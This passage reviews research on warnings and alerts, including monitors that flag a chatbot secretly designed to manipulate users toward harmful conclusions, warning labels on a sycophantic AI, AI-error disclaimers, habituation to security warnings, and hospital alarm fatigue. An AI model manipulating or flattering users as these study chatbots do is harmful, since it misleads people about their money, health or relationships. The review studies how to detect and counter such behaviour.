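The classifier agreed with the script on 92% of messages when the researchers selected it, but on only about 80% during the experiment. Based on the average counts, each person in the group that could dismiss warnings received about 8.7 true alerts and 4.1 false ones, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 68%, and the classifier missed about 1.3 manipulative messages per person. These figures assume the script was always right, but human coders found manipulation in only 88% of the messages scripted to contain it, and in 2% of the neutral ones.

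### Exposing a hidden objective

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, measured beliefs instead of choices. Their 488 participants rated the truth of several statements from 0 to 100, then asked a chatbot for advice on a topic where their belief and confidence were low. The chatbot was secretly designed to lead them towards a harmful conclusion. For example, it might recommend high-risk decisions to someone who asked about managing money.

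An interface called DISARM exposed the manipulation to 238 of the participants. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that it could be manipulative and a short tutorial on the interface. The interface then tagged each manipulative reply as applying emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase, an explanation of the tactic and the hidden motive it might serve.

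Participants without DISARM moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's objective, while those with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Participants with DISARM also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0. Smith and colleagues tested the interface only as a whole, so the opening notice alone might account for much of the effect.

DISARM's tags were unusually accurate because they came from the plan the chatbot wrote before each reply, rather than from a detector. The interface displayed the tactic named in that plan. An outside monitor would not have access to such a plan. When Smith and colleagues tried a classifier that used only the text, its agreement with two human annotators was barely better than chance, and the annotators agreed only moderately with each other. Human coders agreed much more closely in the AI Watchdog experiment, probably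 because its script called for obvious behaviour, such as claiming to remember the smell of bread. A monitor that detects such obvious examples may do much worse with subtle manipulation.

Smith and colleagues also coded all 1,927 messages that DISARM users sent. A message could belong to more than one category.

| What the user did | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Continued without resistance | 40.5% |
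| Disputed the content | 28.4% |
| Redirected the chatbot, for example by asking for alternatives or refusing a request | 24.0% |
| Expressed disbelief, discomfort or anger | 7.0% |
| Challenged the chatbot's motives | 4.6% |

Requests for sources or proof, which the table includes under disputed content, made up only 1.1% of messages. There were 21 of these messages, so at most 21 of the 238 users (9%) asked for evidence. About 89 messages challenged the chatbot's motives, so at most 37% of users did this. The study could not measure how many people would have disengaged, because everyone had to send at least seven messages.

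These figures do not show that the disclosures caused people to push back, because Smith and colleagues did not code the messages of people without DISARM, and at least a quarter of the coded messages came before the first notice. People who resisted less tended to shift their beliefs more, but this may be because people who were hard to persuade argued more.

The chatbot was manipulative in every conversation, so the experiment also cannot show whether users became more discerning or just more distrustful. A user who stopped believing anything after the first notice would have resisted as well as one who judged each reply on its merits. By the end, DISARM users had lost somewhat more faith than other users in AI assistants in general having users' best interests in mind. Three other measures of trust in AI assistants showed no such difference, but everyone had learned about the manipulation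 by then, which could have hidden a broader loss of trust among DISARM users.

### General warnings that AI makes mistakes

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. The notice appears with right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't help users tell which ones to doubt. They can respond only by being more careful with every answer.

Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such warnings in three experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants classified pictures of tissue as diseased or healthy by which colour of cell was more common. A simulated AI gave the right advice for 50 of 60 pictures but was always wrong about one type. In the first experiment, people who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the pictures of this type. The error rate was 20% for people who read that 80% of the recommendations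 were correct, and 29% for people who read neither statement. Only the group that read about the 20% of wrong recommendations did significantly better than the uninformed group, and only in the second half of the assisted task.

In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes also reduced errors on these pictures, from about 30% to 17%. The third experiment repeated the test with a new group who read the warning but classified the pictures without AI advice.

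| Errors in the third experiment | Warned, with AI | Not warned, with AI | Warned, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures the AI always got wrong | 32% | 35% | 4% |
| All 60 pictures | 6.3% | 6.5% | 3.2% |
| The same type of picture, after the AI was switched off | 15% | 24% | 6% |

This time, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was giving advice. Warned users made about twice as many errors overall as people working alone. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still protected people from repeating the AI's mistakes later. Their evidence is that once the AI was off, only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the unaided group. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly then, so the evidence for this protection is weak. People could also do this task well unaided. If the AI had been much better at it than they were, they might have gained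 more from its good advice than they lost from its errors.

About 85% of warned users and 81% of unwarned users said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice. Both groups estimated that about 20% of the recommendations were wrong, close to the true figure of 17%, but they still often followed the wrong ones.

Warnings about flattery have a similar weakness. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to an AI about a conflict in one of their relationships. The AI tended to tell them what they wanted to hear. Some people saw labels, the strongest of which warned about this tendency and its effect on relationships and well-being. The labels changed people's view of the AI but did not make them meaningfully more willing to repair the relationship or less convinced that they were in the right. A user who sees a label beforehand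 still has to spot the flattery in a particular reply, which AI Watchdog's dog and DISARM's tags did for people.

### Doubting an answer, checking it and following it

A warning can change what people think of an answer without changing what they do with it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) therefore separates three outcomes. Scepticism means recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification means checking it against another source, though people who check may still miss the error. Reliance means letting the answer affect a decision, which differs from relying on a detector when it gives no alarm.

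All 18 studies in the comparison examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. None examined all three. If a warning fails to reduce reliance in such a study, researchers cannot tell whether people ignored the warning, believed it but did not bother to check, or checked and missed the error.

Vicente and Matute's participants were sceptical enough to estimate the AI's error rate, yet still relied on its bad advice. In the AI Watchdog experiment, reliance fell but scepticism did not measurably rise. DISARM increased scepticism and reduced the chatbot's influence, but few users asked for evidence.

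Blanchard and colleagues found the weakest and most mixed evidence for general warnings. In one trial they reviewed, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study, with 400 participants, permanently displaying a disclaimer and highlighting uncertain words each reduced reliance on wrong advice in some conditions but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail looked more promising, because people could use them to decide which answers to check.

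Links to sources can also help. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a chatbot's answers, some right and some wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Explanations that contradicted themselves also reduced reliance on wrong answers.

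People may not learn from experience whether to trust an AI adviser unless they find out which of its answers were right. In the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted to an adviser's quality over repeated conversations only when they received explicit feedback on the right answers. Similarly, users may not learn whether to trust a monitor if they never find out which of its alerts were false.

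### When the monitor is wrong

Experimenters have to measure how people treat both sound advice and manipulation to find out whether a monitor helps them tell the two apart or just makes them suspicious of both. In this table, the figures for steered suggestions come from the AI Watchdog experiment, and the figures for sound suggestions are hypothetical.

| | Steered suggestions followed | Sound suggestions followed |
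|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 72% | 72% |
| Monitor that causes general distrust | 54% | 54% |
| Monitor that improves discernment | 54% | 72% |

Participants in that experiment made some choices after neutral messages, but the published compliance rate covers only the steered choices, so it would look the same in either case.

A rough calculation shows how many sound suggestions false alerts might have led people to reject. The dismissable warnings stopped each person from following about 1.8 steered suggestions, or about 0.2 for each of the 8.7 true alerts. If each of the 4.1 false alerts marked a sound suggestion and deterred people just as much, each person would have rejected about 0.8 sound suggestions. The warnings would then be worthwhile if following a steered suggestion did more than about half as much harm as rejecting a sound one. The assumption that false alerts are as persuasive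 as true ones is plausible, because they nearly were with the wearable fact-checker.

A direct test would show people both manipulative and sound replies and add alerts to some of them at random. Researchers would record whether people followed each reply, whether they looked for independent evidence, and whether that evidence led them to the right conclusion. The test would also have to run long enough to show whether people became habituated to the alerts and stopped noticing them. Neither AI Watchdog nor DISARM was tested this way.

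*The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about errors in chatbot replies. Twelve people answered quiz questions using replies about a fictional company, and could open the company's documents to check. They answered 78% of questions correctly without highlighting, 84% when one colour marked suspect sentences, and 88% when two colours distinguished contradictions from unsupported claims. Adding explanations to the two colours did not improve accuracy (87%), although people tended to rank that version as the most useful. They opened the documents about 9 times per 20 replies with explanations and 12 times with the two colours alone, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

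Kamei and colleagues then gave the same people 20 more replies and reversed the detector's labels in half of them. Accuracy was 78.6% on the replies with reversed labels, about the same as it had been without highlighting, and 90.0% on the others. There was no clear sign that people opened the documents more often when the labels were wrong, even though the instructions had said that highlights were not necessarily errors.

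This is only preliminary evidence that wrong alerts mislead people about chatbot answers. The two sets of replies were to different questions, so one set may have been harder. Everyone also saw both sets at the end of a long session. The test did not separate false alarms from misses, or measure whether people who opened a document found the relevant passage.

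## Why repeated alerts stop being noticed

The experiments on chatbot warnings were too short to show whether people would eventually stop noticing them. Computer security researchers have studied repetition for longer, because browsers, phones and antivirus programs show people the same few warnings for years. They have found that people overlook a warning because they have seen it too often (habituation), but also because they are busy with something else when it appears.

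### How habituation works

When people first see a warning, their brains form a memory of it. The next time they see it, the brain automatically compares it with that memory and responds less if the two match. Each repetition strengthens the memory, so the response keeps weakening. If the warning doesn't appear for a while, the memory fades and the response partly recovers. A warning that looks different no longer matches the memory, so it attracts attention again. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) takes this account from a 1970 theory by the psychologists Groves and Thompson and applies it to computer security warnings.

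Vance and colleagues describe habituation as a way of filtering out stimuli that have not led to anything relevant. People can therefore stop noticing even an accurate alert, such as a reminder to back up files, when the harm it warns of is rare, delayed or invisible.

Habituation is involuntary, and biologists have found it even in single-celled protozoa. It reduces people's attention to a repeated alert. This differs from habit, which is a learned response such as clicking "OK" whenever a box appears.

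### What brain scans and eye trackers show

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used fMRI and found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that.

Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, scanned the brains of 22 people as they looked at 20 security warnings and 20 screenshots of ordinary programs such as Word and Excel. Each image appeared six times, in random order. As the images were repeated, activity fell in 13 brain regions and rose in two others, which belong to a network associated with mind-wandering. Some regions responded more strongly to warnings than to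 ordinary screenshots, but activity in those regions fell about as much for both with repetition.

General tiredness doesn't explain the decline, since screenshots shown only once drew a stronger response than the last showing of the repeated pictures in nearly every region. The cry-wolf effect doesn't explain it either, because participants faced no real threats and never learned whether a warning was right. Some pictures, such as those of spreadsheets, weren't warnings, so they couldn't be false alarms.

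Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive workdays while an eye tracker counted their fixations, the brief pauses during which the eyes take in detail. Each person saw 40 warnings four times a day, mixed with other pictures, and rated how severe each warning was. The average number of fixations fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth.

Within a day, people made about a quarter of a fixation fewer with each further viewing, a drop of about 0.76 between the first viewing and the fourth. By the next morning they had regained only about 0.37, or roughly half. Over four nights, the unrecovered losses add up to about 1.6 fixations, close to the 1.75 that people lost between the first day and the last.

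Vance and colleagues acknowledge that people who look less at a familiar warning may still respond correctly because they recognise it at a glance. They therefore ran another experiment to measure what people did.

### Three weeks of risky apps

Vance and colleagues built an online app store and told 102 students that it had no connection with the research team. On each of 15 weekdays, students had to pick three of ten unfamiliar apps, install them on their own phones and rank them. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The instructions ruled out any app that requested permission to delete photos, charge purchases to a credit card, record through the microphone at any time or sell browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on these four permissions before they started.

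Students saw fewer than five warnings a day, and 37% of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. At first, students rejected 87% of the apps with a forbidden permission. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected only 55%.

In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, each warning a student had seen lowered the odds of rejecting the next risky app by about 2.7%. After 71 warnings, the average total, the odds would fall from about 8 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1. The odds roughly doubled when a risky app came after a break of at least a day, but this increase was only just statistically significant.

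When the experiment ended, students were still concerned about the forbidden permissions, rating their concern at 6 out of 7 on average, compared with 2 for the harmless ones. This fits a loss of attention better than a changed view of the danger. But students were rating the permissions themselves, so they could have found them worrying and still doubted that this particular store was dangerous.

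### Warnings that change their appearance

To slow the decline, the research group designed "polymorphic" warnings, which keep changing their appearance. In an earlier brain-imaging study, *From Warning to Wallpaper*, the group had tested 12 variations and found that four held attention best: adding a symbol, turning the background red, and making the warning jiggle or zoom in. Vance and colleagues used these four in the five-day experiment. For the app store, they created 16 designs, half of them animated, and gave 47 of the students a new set of four every four days.

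| | Same appearance | Changing appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixations lost with each viewing on the same day | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Risky apps rejected at the start | 87% | 87% |
| Risky apps rejected after three weeks | 55% | 76% |
| Fall in the odds of rejection with each warning | 2.7% | 1.2% |

Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the loss of fixations within a day by about a third and the decline in safe choices by more than half. This result also helps separate habituation from learned distrust. Distrust alone cannot explain why the two groups ended 21 percentage points apart, because students in both groups came to no harm when they installed risky apps. Vance and colleagues accept that this lack of harm may have contributed, since students could have concluded that the warnings didn't matter.

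The group with changing warnings still declined by 11 points, which could reflect distrust, remaining habituation or impatience with a repetitive task. An unfamiliar design may also interrupt a habitual click as well as attract attention, and the experiment could not separate these effects.

By the end, students with changing warnings were still installing about a quarter of the risky apps. Their responses also recovered no better after a break than the other group's, although Vance and colleagues had predicted they would. Three weeks is too short to show whether the advantage would last for a year, by which time even 16 designs would have become familiar. In Campus Technology's *Research* (2018), Anderson says designers need to vary warnings enough to hold attention without annoying people, and Vance advises them to use warnings sparingly.

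### Alerts that look alike

People can be habituated to an alert they have never seen, which psychologists call generalisation. If the brain compares a new message with its memory of similar ones, people may respond to a warning that resembles a calendar reminder as weakly as they have come to respond to calendar reminders. Ordinary notifications are frequent enough to create many chances for this. A study of 40,191 Android users cited by Vance and colleagues found that people received nearly 26 a day.

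In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) report an online experiment in which habituation to a frequent notification unrelated to security carried over to a security warning shown only once. People paid less attention to the warning and were less likely to follow it, and the effect depended on how similar the two messages were. A later paper with the same main title (2025) reports two field experiments and an fMRI study in which giving warnings a different look, or a different way for people to respond, reduced the effect. It adds that habituation may carry over even when a person can consciously tell a warning from a notification.

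People can also overlook a new warning because it resembles a familiar one. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a study by Egelman and colleagues in which people who recognised a warning from a website they trusted were less likely to read a similar one on another site. Repetition can even keep people from noticing that a message has changed. According to Vance and colleagues' review, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed its text, and only 14% noticed immediately.

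People can fail to notice an accurate alert that appears only once a year if it uses the same box, colours and buttons as messages they close every hour. A designer who counts only how often an important alert appears will therefore underestimate habituation to it.

### Warnings that interrupt

A warning can also fail the first time someone sees it if they are in the middle of another task. Psychologists use the term "dual-task interference" for the loss of performance when two tasks compete. One explanation is that the tasks share a limited mental capacity. Another is that both need the same mental process, which can handle only one at a time.

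In *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) tested how holding a code in memory affected responses to permission warnings in 24 people in an fMRI scanner. Participants first learned which permissions a browser extension should not have, then had about seven seconds to accept or reject each warning. When a warning appeared while they were holding a seven-digit code in memory, they responded wrongly 22.9% of the time. When it appeared just after they had recalled the code, the error rate was 8.8%, only slightly higher than the 7.4% when they had no code to remember.

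Habituation cannot explain this difference. Everyone saw 18 warnings in each part, and the order of the parts was random, so people had seen about as many warnings before the interrupting ones as before the others. The scans suggested that people had trouble retrieving what they had learned. A brain region involved in recalling facts was less active when the warning interrupted the memory task, and people with a larger drop in activity tended to have a larger increase in errors.

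Jenkins and colleagues then worked with Google engineers to find better moments to show a real message, which offered to remove unwanted software from the Chrome browser. They paid 856 people online to watch a short video, summarise it on another website and copy a confirmation code onto a payment page. Each person saw the message once, at one of nine moments.

| When the message appeared | People who ignored it |
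|---|---|
| Waiting for a page to load | 22% |
| Waiting for a file to process | 24% |
| Just after the video | 44% |
| When the first page opened | 45% |
| On switching to another website | 46% |
| While moving the mouse to close the window | 74% |
| While typing | 78% |
| During the video | 79% |
| While copying the confirmation code | 87% |

People were significantly less likely to ignore the message at every pause than during any task, but some pauses worked better than others. After finishing a video, people could move on to the next step, and more than four in ten did so without responding, whereas during an enforced wait they had nothing else to do.

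These percentages measure whether people noticed the message more than whether they followed its advice. Jenkins and colleagues counted a click on "Dismiss" as a response because some people in a pilot test had sensibly dismissed the message, suspecting it was malicious. Some interrupting messages also appeared near the end of the task, when people had less time to respond, although the analysis adjusted for how long each message was visible. People who responded during a pause moved the mouse pointer more slowly and less directly, which is further evidence of attention because people tend to move it that way when they are reading and thinking.

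Interference is a small-scale form of overload, in which one alert and one task together are more than a person can handle. It depends on what the person is doing when the alert appears, while habituation depends on what they have seen before, so the two need different remedies. Changing a warning's colours may not help if it appears while someone is memorising a code, and better timing may not help if they have already seen the warning hundreds of times.

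Waiting for a better moment also works only for alerts that can be delayed. An offer to clean up a browser is as useful five minutes later, but a warning about a dangerous website has to appear before the page opens. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite Jenkins and colleagues' study as a reason to test the timing of chatbot warnings instead of assuming that immediate warnings work best.

### Browser warnings that most people heed

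Laboratory studies in the 2000s led many security specialists to believe that people ignore nearly all computer warnings. In one study, between 55% and 90% of participants, depending on the browser, continued to their bank's website despite a warning that the connection might not be safe. But when other researchers repeated that study, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

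In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) measured how people responded to more than 25 million warnings during everyday browsing in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox. They collected the data in mid-2013 from users who had agreed to share statistics. Some warnings were about malware (malicious software) or phishing, in which a fake site tries to trick people into giving away passwords. Others appeared when a site's certificate, the digital document that proves its identity, failed a check. Each warning filled the page, and people could leave or click through to the site.

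| Warnings that people clicked through | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People usually heeded five of the six kinds of warning. The exception was Chrome's certificate warning, so responses can vary a lot even among full-page warnings in the same browser.

The warnings' accuracy probably explains much of that variation. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were true, whereas certificate checks often fail because a site's owner has made a harmless mistake. Repetition alone looks like a weaker explanation. Over about five weeks, Chrome installations with at least one malware warning showed an average of 2.8, and those with at least one certificate warning showed an average of 3.7. That gap seems too small to make people three times as likely to click through, though some may have been seeing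 certificate warnings for years.

The two browsers' click-through rates for certificate warnings differ partly because Chrome repeated the warning at every visit, while Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site. Akhawe and Felt imagine a person who turns back from one suspect site but visits another nine times. That person's click-through rate would be 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, despite identical choices. Chrome also blocked access to some important sites when their certificates failed, which removed warnings that people might have been especially likely to heed. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this blocking could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. Firefox required three clicks to continue and Chrome only one, but they doubt that the extra clicks mattered much, because Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took more clicks than Firefox's and people still clicked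 through them more often.

Akhawe and Felt did find a pattern that resembles habituation among Chrome's certificate warnings. The table shows the three main problems.

| Certificate problem | Share of certificate warnings | Clicked through | Time within which about half of those clicks came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer not trusted | 56% | 82% | 1.7 seconds |
| Name does not match the site | 25% | 63% | 2.2 seconds |
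| Expired | 18% | 57% | 2.7 seconds |

People clicked through the most common warning more often and faster than the others, which Akhawe and Felt interpret as a sign of warning fatigue. They also suggest that the click-through rate may be higher because regular users of a site expect the warning. A site whose certificate comes from an untrusted issuer triggers it at every visit, whereas an expired certificate comes as a surprise on a site that used to work. The most common problem may also be the one that is most often harmless. Because the figures combine millions of users, they can't show whether any one person's response weakened with repetition.

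Few people looked into the reason for a warning before deciding. They clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings. Like the students who turned back from Kaiser and colleagues' disinformation warnings, most people who heeded a browser warning probably did so without checking whether it was justified. The full-page design may have helped because people could not overlook the warning, whereas they could leave the message about unwanted software on the screen and keep working.

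Google used these results to revise its warnings. Akhawe and Felt planned to test a version of Chrome that remembered exceptions. Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues tested six experimental certificate warnings, shown 130,754 times in total, to find out whether imagery, extra steps or visual style explained Firefox's lower click-through rate. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found that people ignored Chrome's malware warning about a fifth of the time, and that users' browsing history affected whether they heeded it. Both browsers have redesigned their warnings since 2013, so the click-through rates in these studies do not describe current versions.

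## Too many alerts in hospitals and security teams

People rarely see more than a few browser warnings a month, and each takes only seconds to deal with. But nurses and network security analysts can receive hundreds of alerts a day, and even if they notice and believe every one, they may not have time to investigate them all.

### When alerts need more time than people have

Suppose a security team receives 500 alerts a day and each takes ten minutes to investigate. Investigating them all would take about 83 hours, or more than ten eight-hour shifts. One analyst can investigate 48 alerts in a shift. If 9 of the 500 are true and the analyst chooses at random, those 48 will include fewer than one true alert on average.

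Delays build up well before the alerts exceed the analyst's capacity, because alerts arrive unevenly. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple formula for one worker when alerts arrive at random and the time each one takes varies widely around an average. If r is the share of the worker's time that alerts take up, then in the long run

average wait = average handling time × r / (1 − r)

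| Alerts per eight-hour shift, at ten minutes each | Share of the analyst's time | Average wait before the analyst starts on an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 36 | 75% | 30 minutes |
| 43 | 90% | nearly 90 minutes |
| 48 or more | 100% or more | keeps growing |

A true alert can therefore wait an hour and a half even if the analyst trusts the detector completely. Slow responses where alerts are common do not by themselves show that people have become distrustful or habituated.

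People who cannot get through the queue find ways to shorten it. They can answer the alerts they judge serious from experience, deal with several at once, silence the sound, or switch the detector off. Each of these saves time but carries a different risk. People who sort alerts by habit neglect unfamiliar problems, batching delays the response to the earliest alert, and switching off a detector also removes its future true alerts.

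Twenty-seven nurses in southwest China described most of these to Zhu, Wei and colleagues for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care* (2025). Some nurses glanced at the monitor and let it keep beeping if the patient seemed to be in no danger. One had seen colleagues turn off blood pressure monitoring, which meant the machine would stay silent even if the pressure fell to 20. Others prevented alarms by preparing a new infusion before the old one ran out.

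Such shortcuts seem to be common. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) reports that intensive care nurses responded ineffectively to 61% of alarms before they received a manual on managing them. However, the study counted silencing an alarm without investigating it as ineffective, and an experienced nurse may sometimes be right to do that. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors, and 30 of them found mainly negative effects. In some, staff had disabled the alarms because they had worn nurses out in the past.

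### How many bedside alarms matter

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alert from the monitors of 461 patients in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco. In 31 days, the monitors produced 2,558,760 alerts, most of which appeared only as text on a screen. The other 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse looking after two patients would hear an alarm from one of them about every four minutes.

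Nurse researchers judged whether 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems were true, using stored heart tracings and, where available, blood pressure and oxygen readings. They judged 88.8% of the alarms to be false.

| Alarm | Number | Share that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular fibrillation (chaotic rhythm) | 158 | 32% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (abnormal fast rhythm) | 3,861 | 87% |
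| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 95% |
| Pause of three seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (abnormal slow rhythm) | 1,260 | 97% |

One patient accounted for 45% of these alarms and may have skewed the overall figure. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms must have been false too.

Many true alarms also required no treatment. Drew and colleagues excluded one patient whose implanted device ended each episode of ventricular tachycardia. Of the 168 true alarms for this rhythm from other patients, only 12 marked episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, the length at which guidelines support drug treatment. All 12 episodes were life-threatening. Including false alarms, about one in 300 ventricular tachycardia alarms marked such an episode.

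Some of the alerts came from settings that did not suit the patient. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat had an average heart rate of 130 to 135, but the alarm limit was 130. Nobody raised the limit, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alerts an hour for six days.

### Whether earlier alarms slow nurses down

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) measured responses using video. The researchers put up to six cameras in patients' rooms at a children's hospital and filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, recording 5,070 alarms. Half the sessions were in intensive care and half on a general ward.

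The researchers called an alarm valid if it correctly described the patient's condition, and actionable if it also led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. In intensive care, 76% of the alarms about patients' conditions were valid but only 13% were actionable. On the ward, 39% were valid and 1% were actionable.

They then timed responses to potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. "Potentially critical" was a broad category that included any vital sign outside its set limits. Timing stopped when the nurse came in or looked through a door or window. The table groups these alarms by the number of nonactionable alarms the same patient had in the previous two hours.

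| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | 0–29 | 30–79 | 80 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care: alarms timed | 70 | 122 | 27 |
| Minutes until nurses had answered half | 1.6 | 6.3 | 16.0 |
| Minutes until nurses had answered 90% | 18.6 | 22.5 | 32.0 |
| Ward: alarms timed | 159 | 211 | 58 |
| Minutes until nurses had answered half | 9.8 | 11.6 | 8.3 |
| Minutes until nurses had answered 90% | 25.0 | 44.6 | 63.8 |

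In intensive care, the median response time was ten times as long after 80 or more nonactionable alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. In both places, the group with the fewest earlier alarms had significantly faster responses than the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

Bonafide and colleagues say that alarm fatigue could explain the pattern, but their sample was too small to adjust for nurses' workload or how ill the patients were. A child who sets off 80 alarms in two hours may also need more care, and a busy nurse will take longer to get to any alarm. The nurse may also have learned, correctly, that this child's monitor goes off whenever the child moves. Because nearly all the alarms were nonactionable, the number of nonactionable alarms was almost the same as the total, so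 the study could not separate the effect of poor accuracy from the effect of volume.

The alarms that nurses answered slowly were also rarely emergencies. If 1% of the 428 timed ward alarms required action, that was only about four alarms. Nurses outside the room could not tell which ones without walking over, because the text message they received gave only the room number and the word "monitor".

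The group's later video study examined some of the missing influences. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that response times varied with how long the nurse had been working, the severity of the patient's condition, the number of patients per nurse, and fatigue. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), responses took more than ten minutes on average, and fewer than 1% of alarms were actionable.

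How quickly staff confirm an alarm can depend heavily on its severity. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. Most were technical, such as alarms for a loose sensor. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms about a patient's condition and 132 seconds to confirm milder ones. The researchers estimated that an extra 100 alarms an hour would add less than a second to the median for severe alarms but about 21 seconds for milder ones.

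This is consistent with people dealing with the most urgent alarms first when time was short. However, severe alarms kept sounding until someone confirmed them at the bedside, while milder ones stopped if the patient's readings returned to normal. Staff therefore had another reason to confirm severe alarms quickly, and confirming an alarm did not prove that they had assessed the patient.

In interviews, 20 staff members gave several reasons for ignoring alarms. A nurse compared the alarms to the boy who cried wolf, and others said people were busy with something else. A physician said each member of a team might assume an alarm was somebody else's problem. Nobody in their departments was specifically assigned to watch the central monitors.

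### Overriding alerts about prescriptions

Prescribing software alerts doctors when they order, for example, a drug that the patient is allergic to or that interacts badly with another medicine. Doctors can then change the order or override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. In the studies that assessed the overrides, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate, usually by comparing patients' records with guidelines. Doctors' most common reasons for overriding alerts were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

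The rates depended heavily on the kind of alert. The table shows the lowest and highest figures from the individual studies that Poly and colleagues list. Some of these figures differ from the ranges in their summary.

| Reason for the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
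| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Poor kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

The range for drug interactions is so wide that it probably reflects differences in the software and the experts' standards as well as in doctors' judgment. Experts in the same study usually agreed closely, but each study used its own criteria.

An override rate alone says little about safety. The share of alerts that doctors wrongly override is

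override rate × share of overrides that are inappropriate

In one intensive care study in the review, doctors overrode 93% of dose alerts, but experts considered 88.8% of those overrides appropriate. This means doctors wrongly overrode about 10% of the alerts. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014) examined alerts about drugs that could be unsafe for people with poor kidney function. Doctors overrode 78.2% of these alerts, but only 29.4% of a sample of 289 overrides were appropriate. If the sample was typical, doctors wrongly overrode about 55% of the alerts.

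The 40 doctors who received more than 20 of these kidney alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among doctors who received fewer. Those 40 doctors received only about 50 kidney alerts each in three years, too few for these alerts alone to have overloaded them. Other alerts in the same system may have contributed to fatigue, or these doctors may have treated patients for whom the alerts seemed less relevant.

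Doctors receive many alerts that do not help them. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) found that only 28 of 382 medication alerts were clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the proportion of all alerts that are relevant may be higher.

### Testing overload against desensitisation

Ancker and colleagues compared overload with desensitisation and found that acceptance falls sharply as alerts accumulate. The 112 primary care clinicians they studied received about 1.3 million reminders, for example about vaccinations or cancer screening, and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

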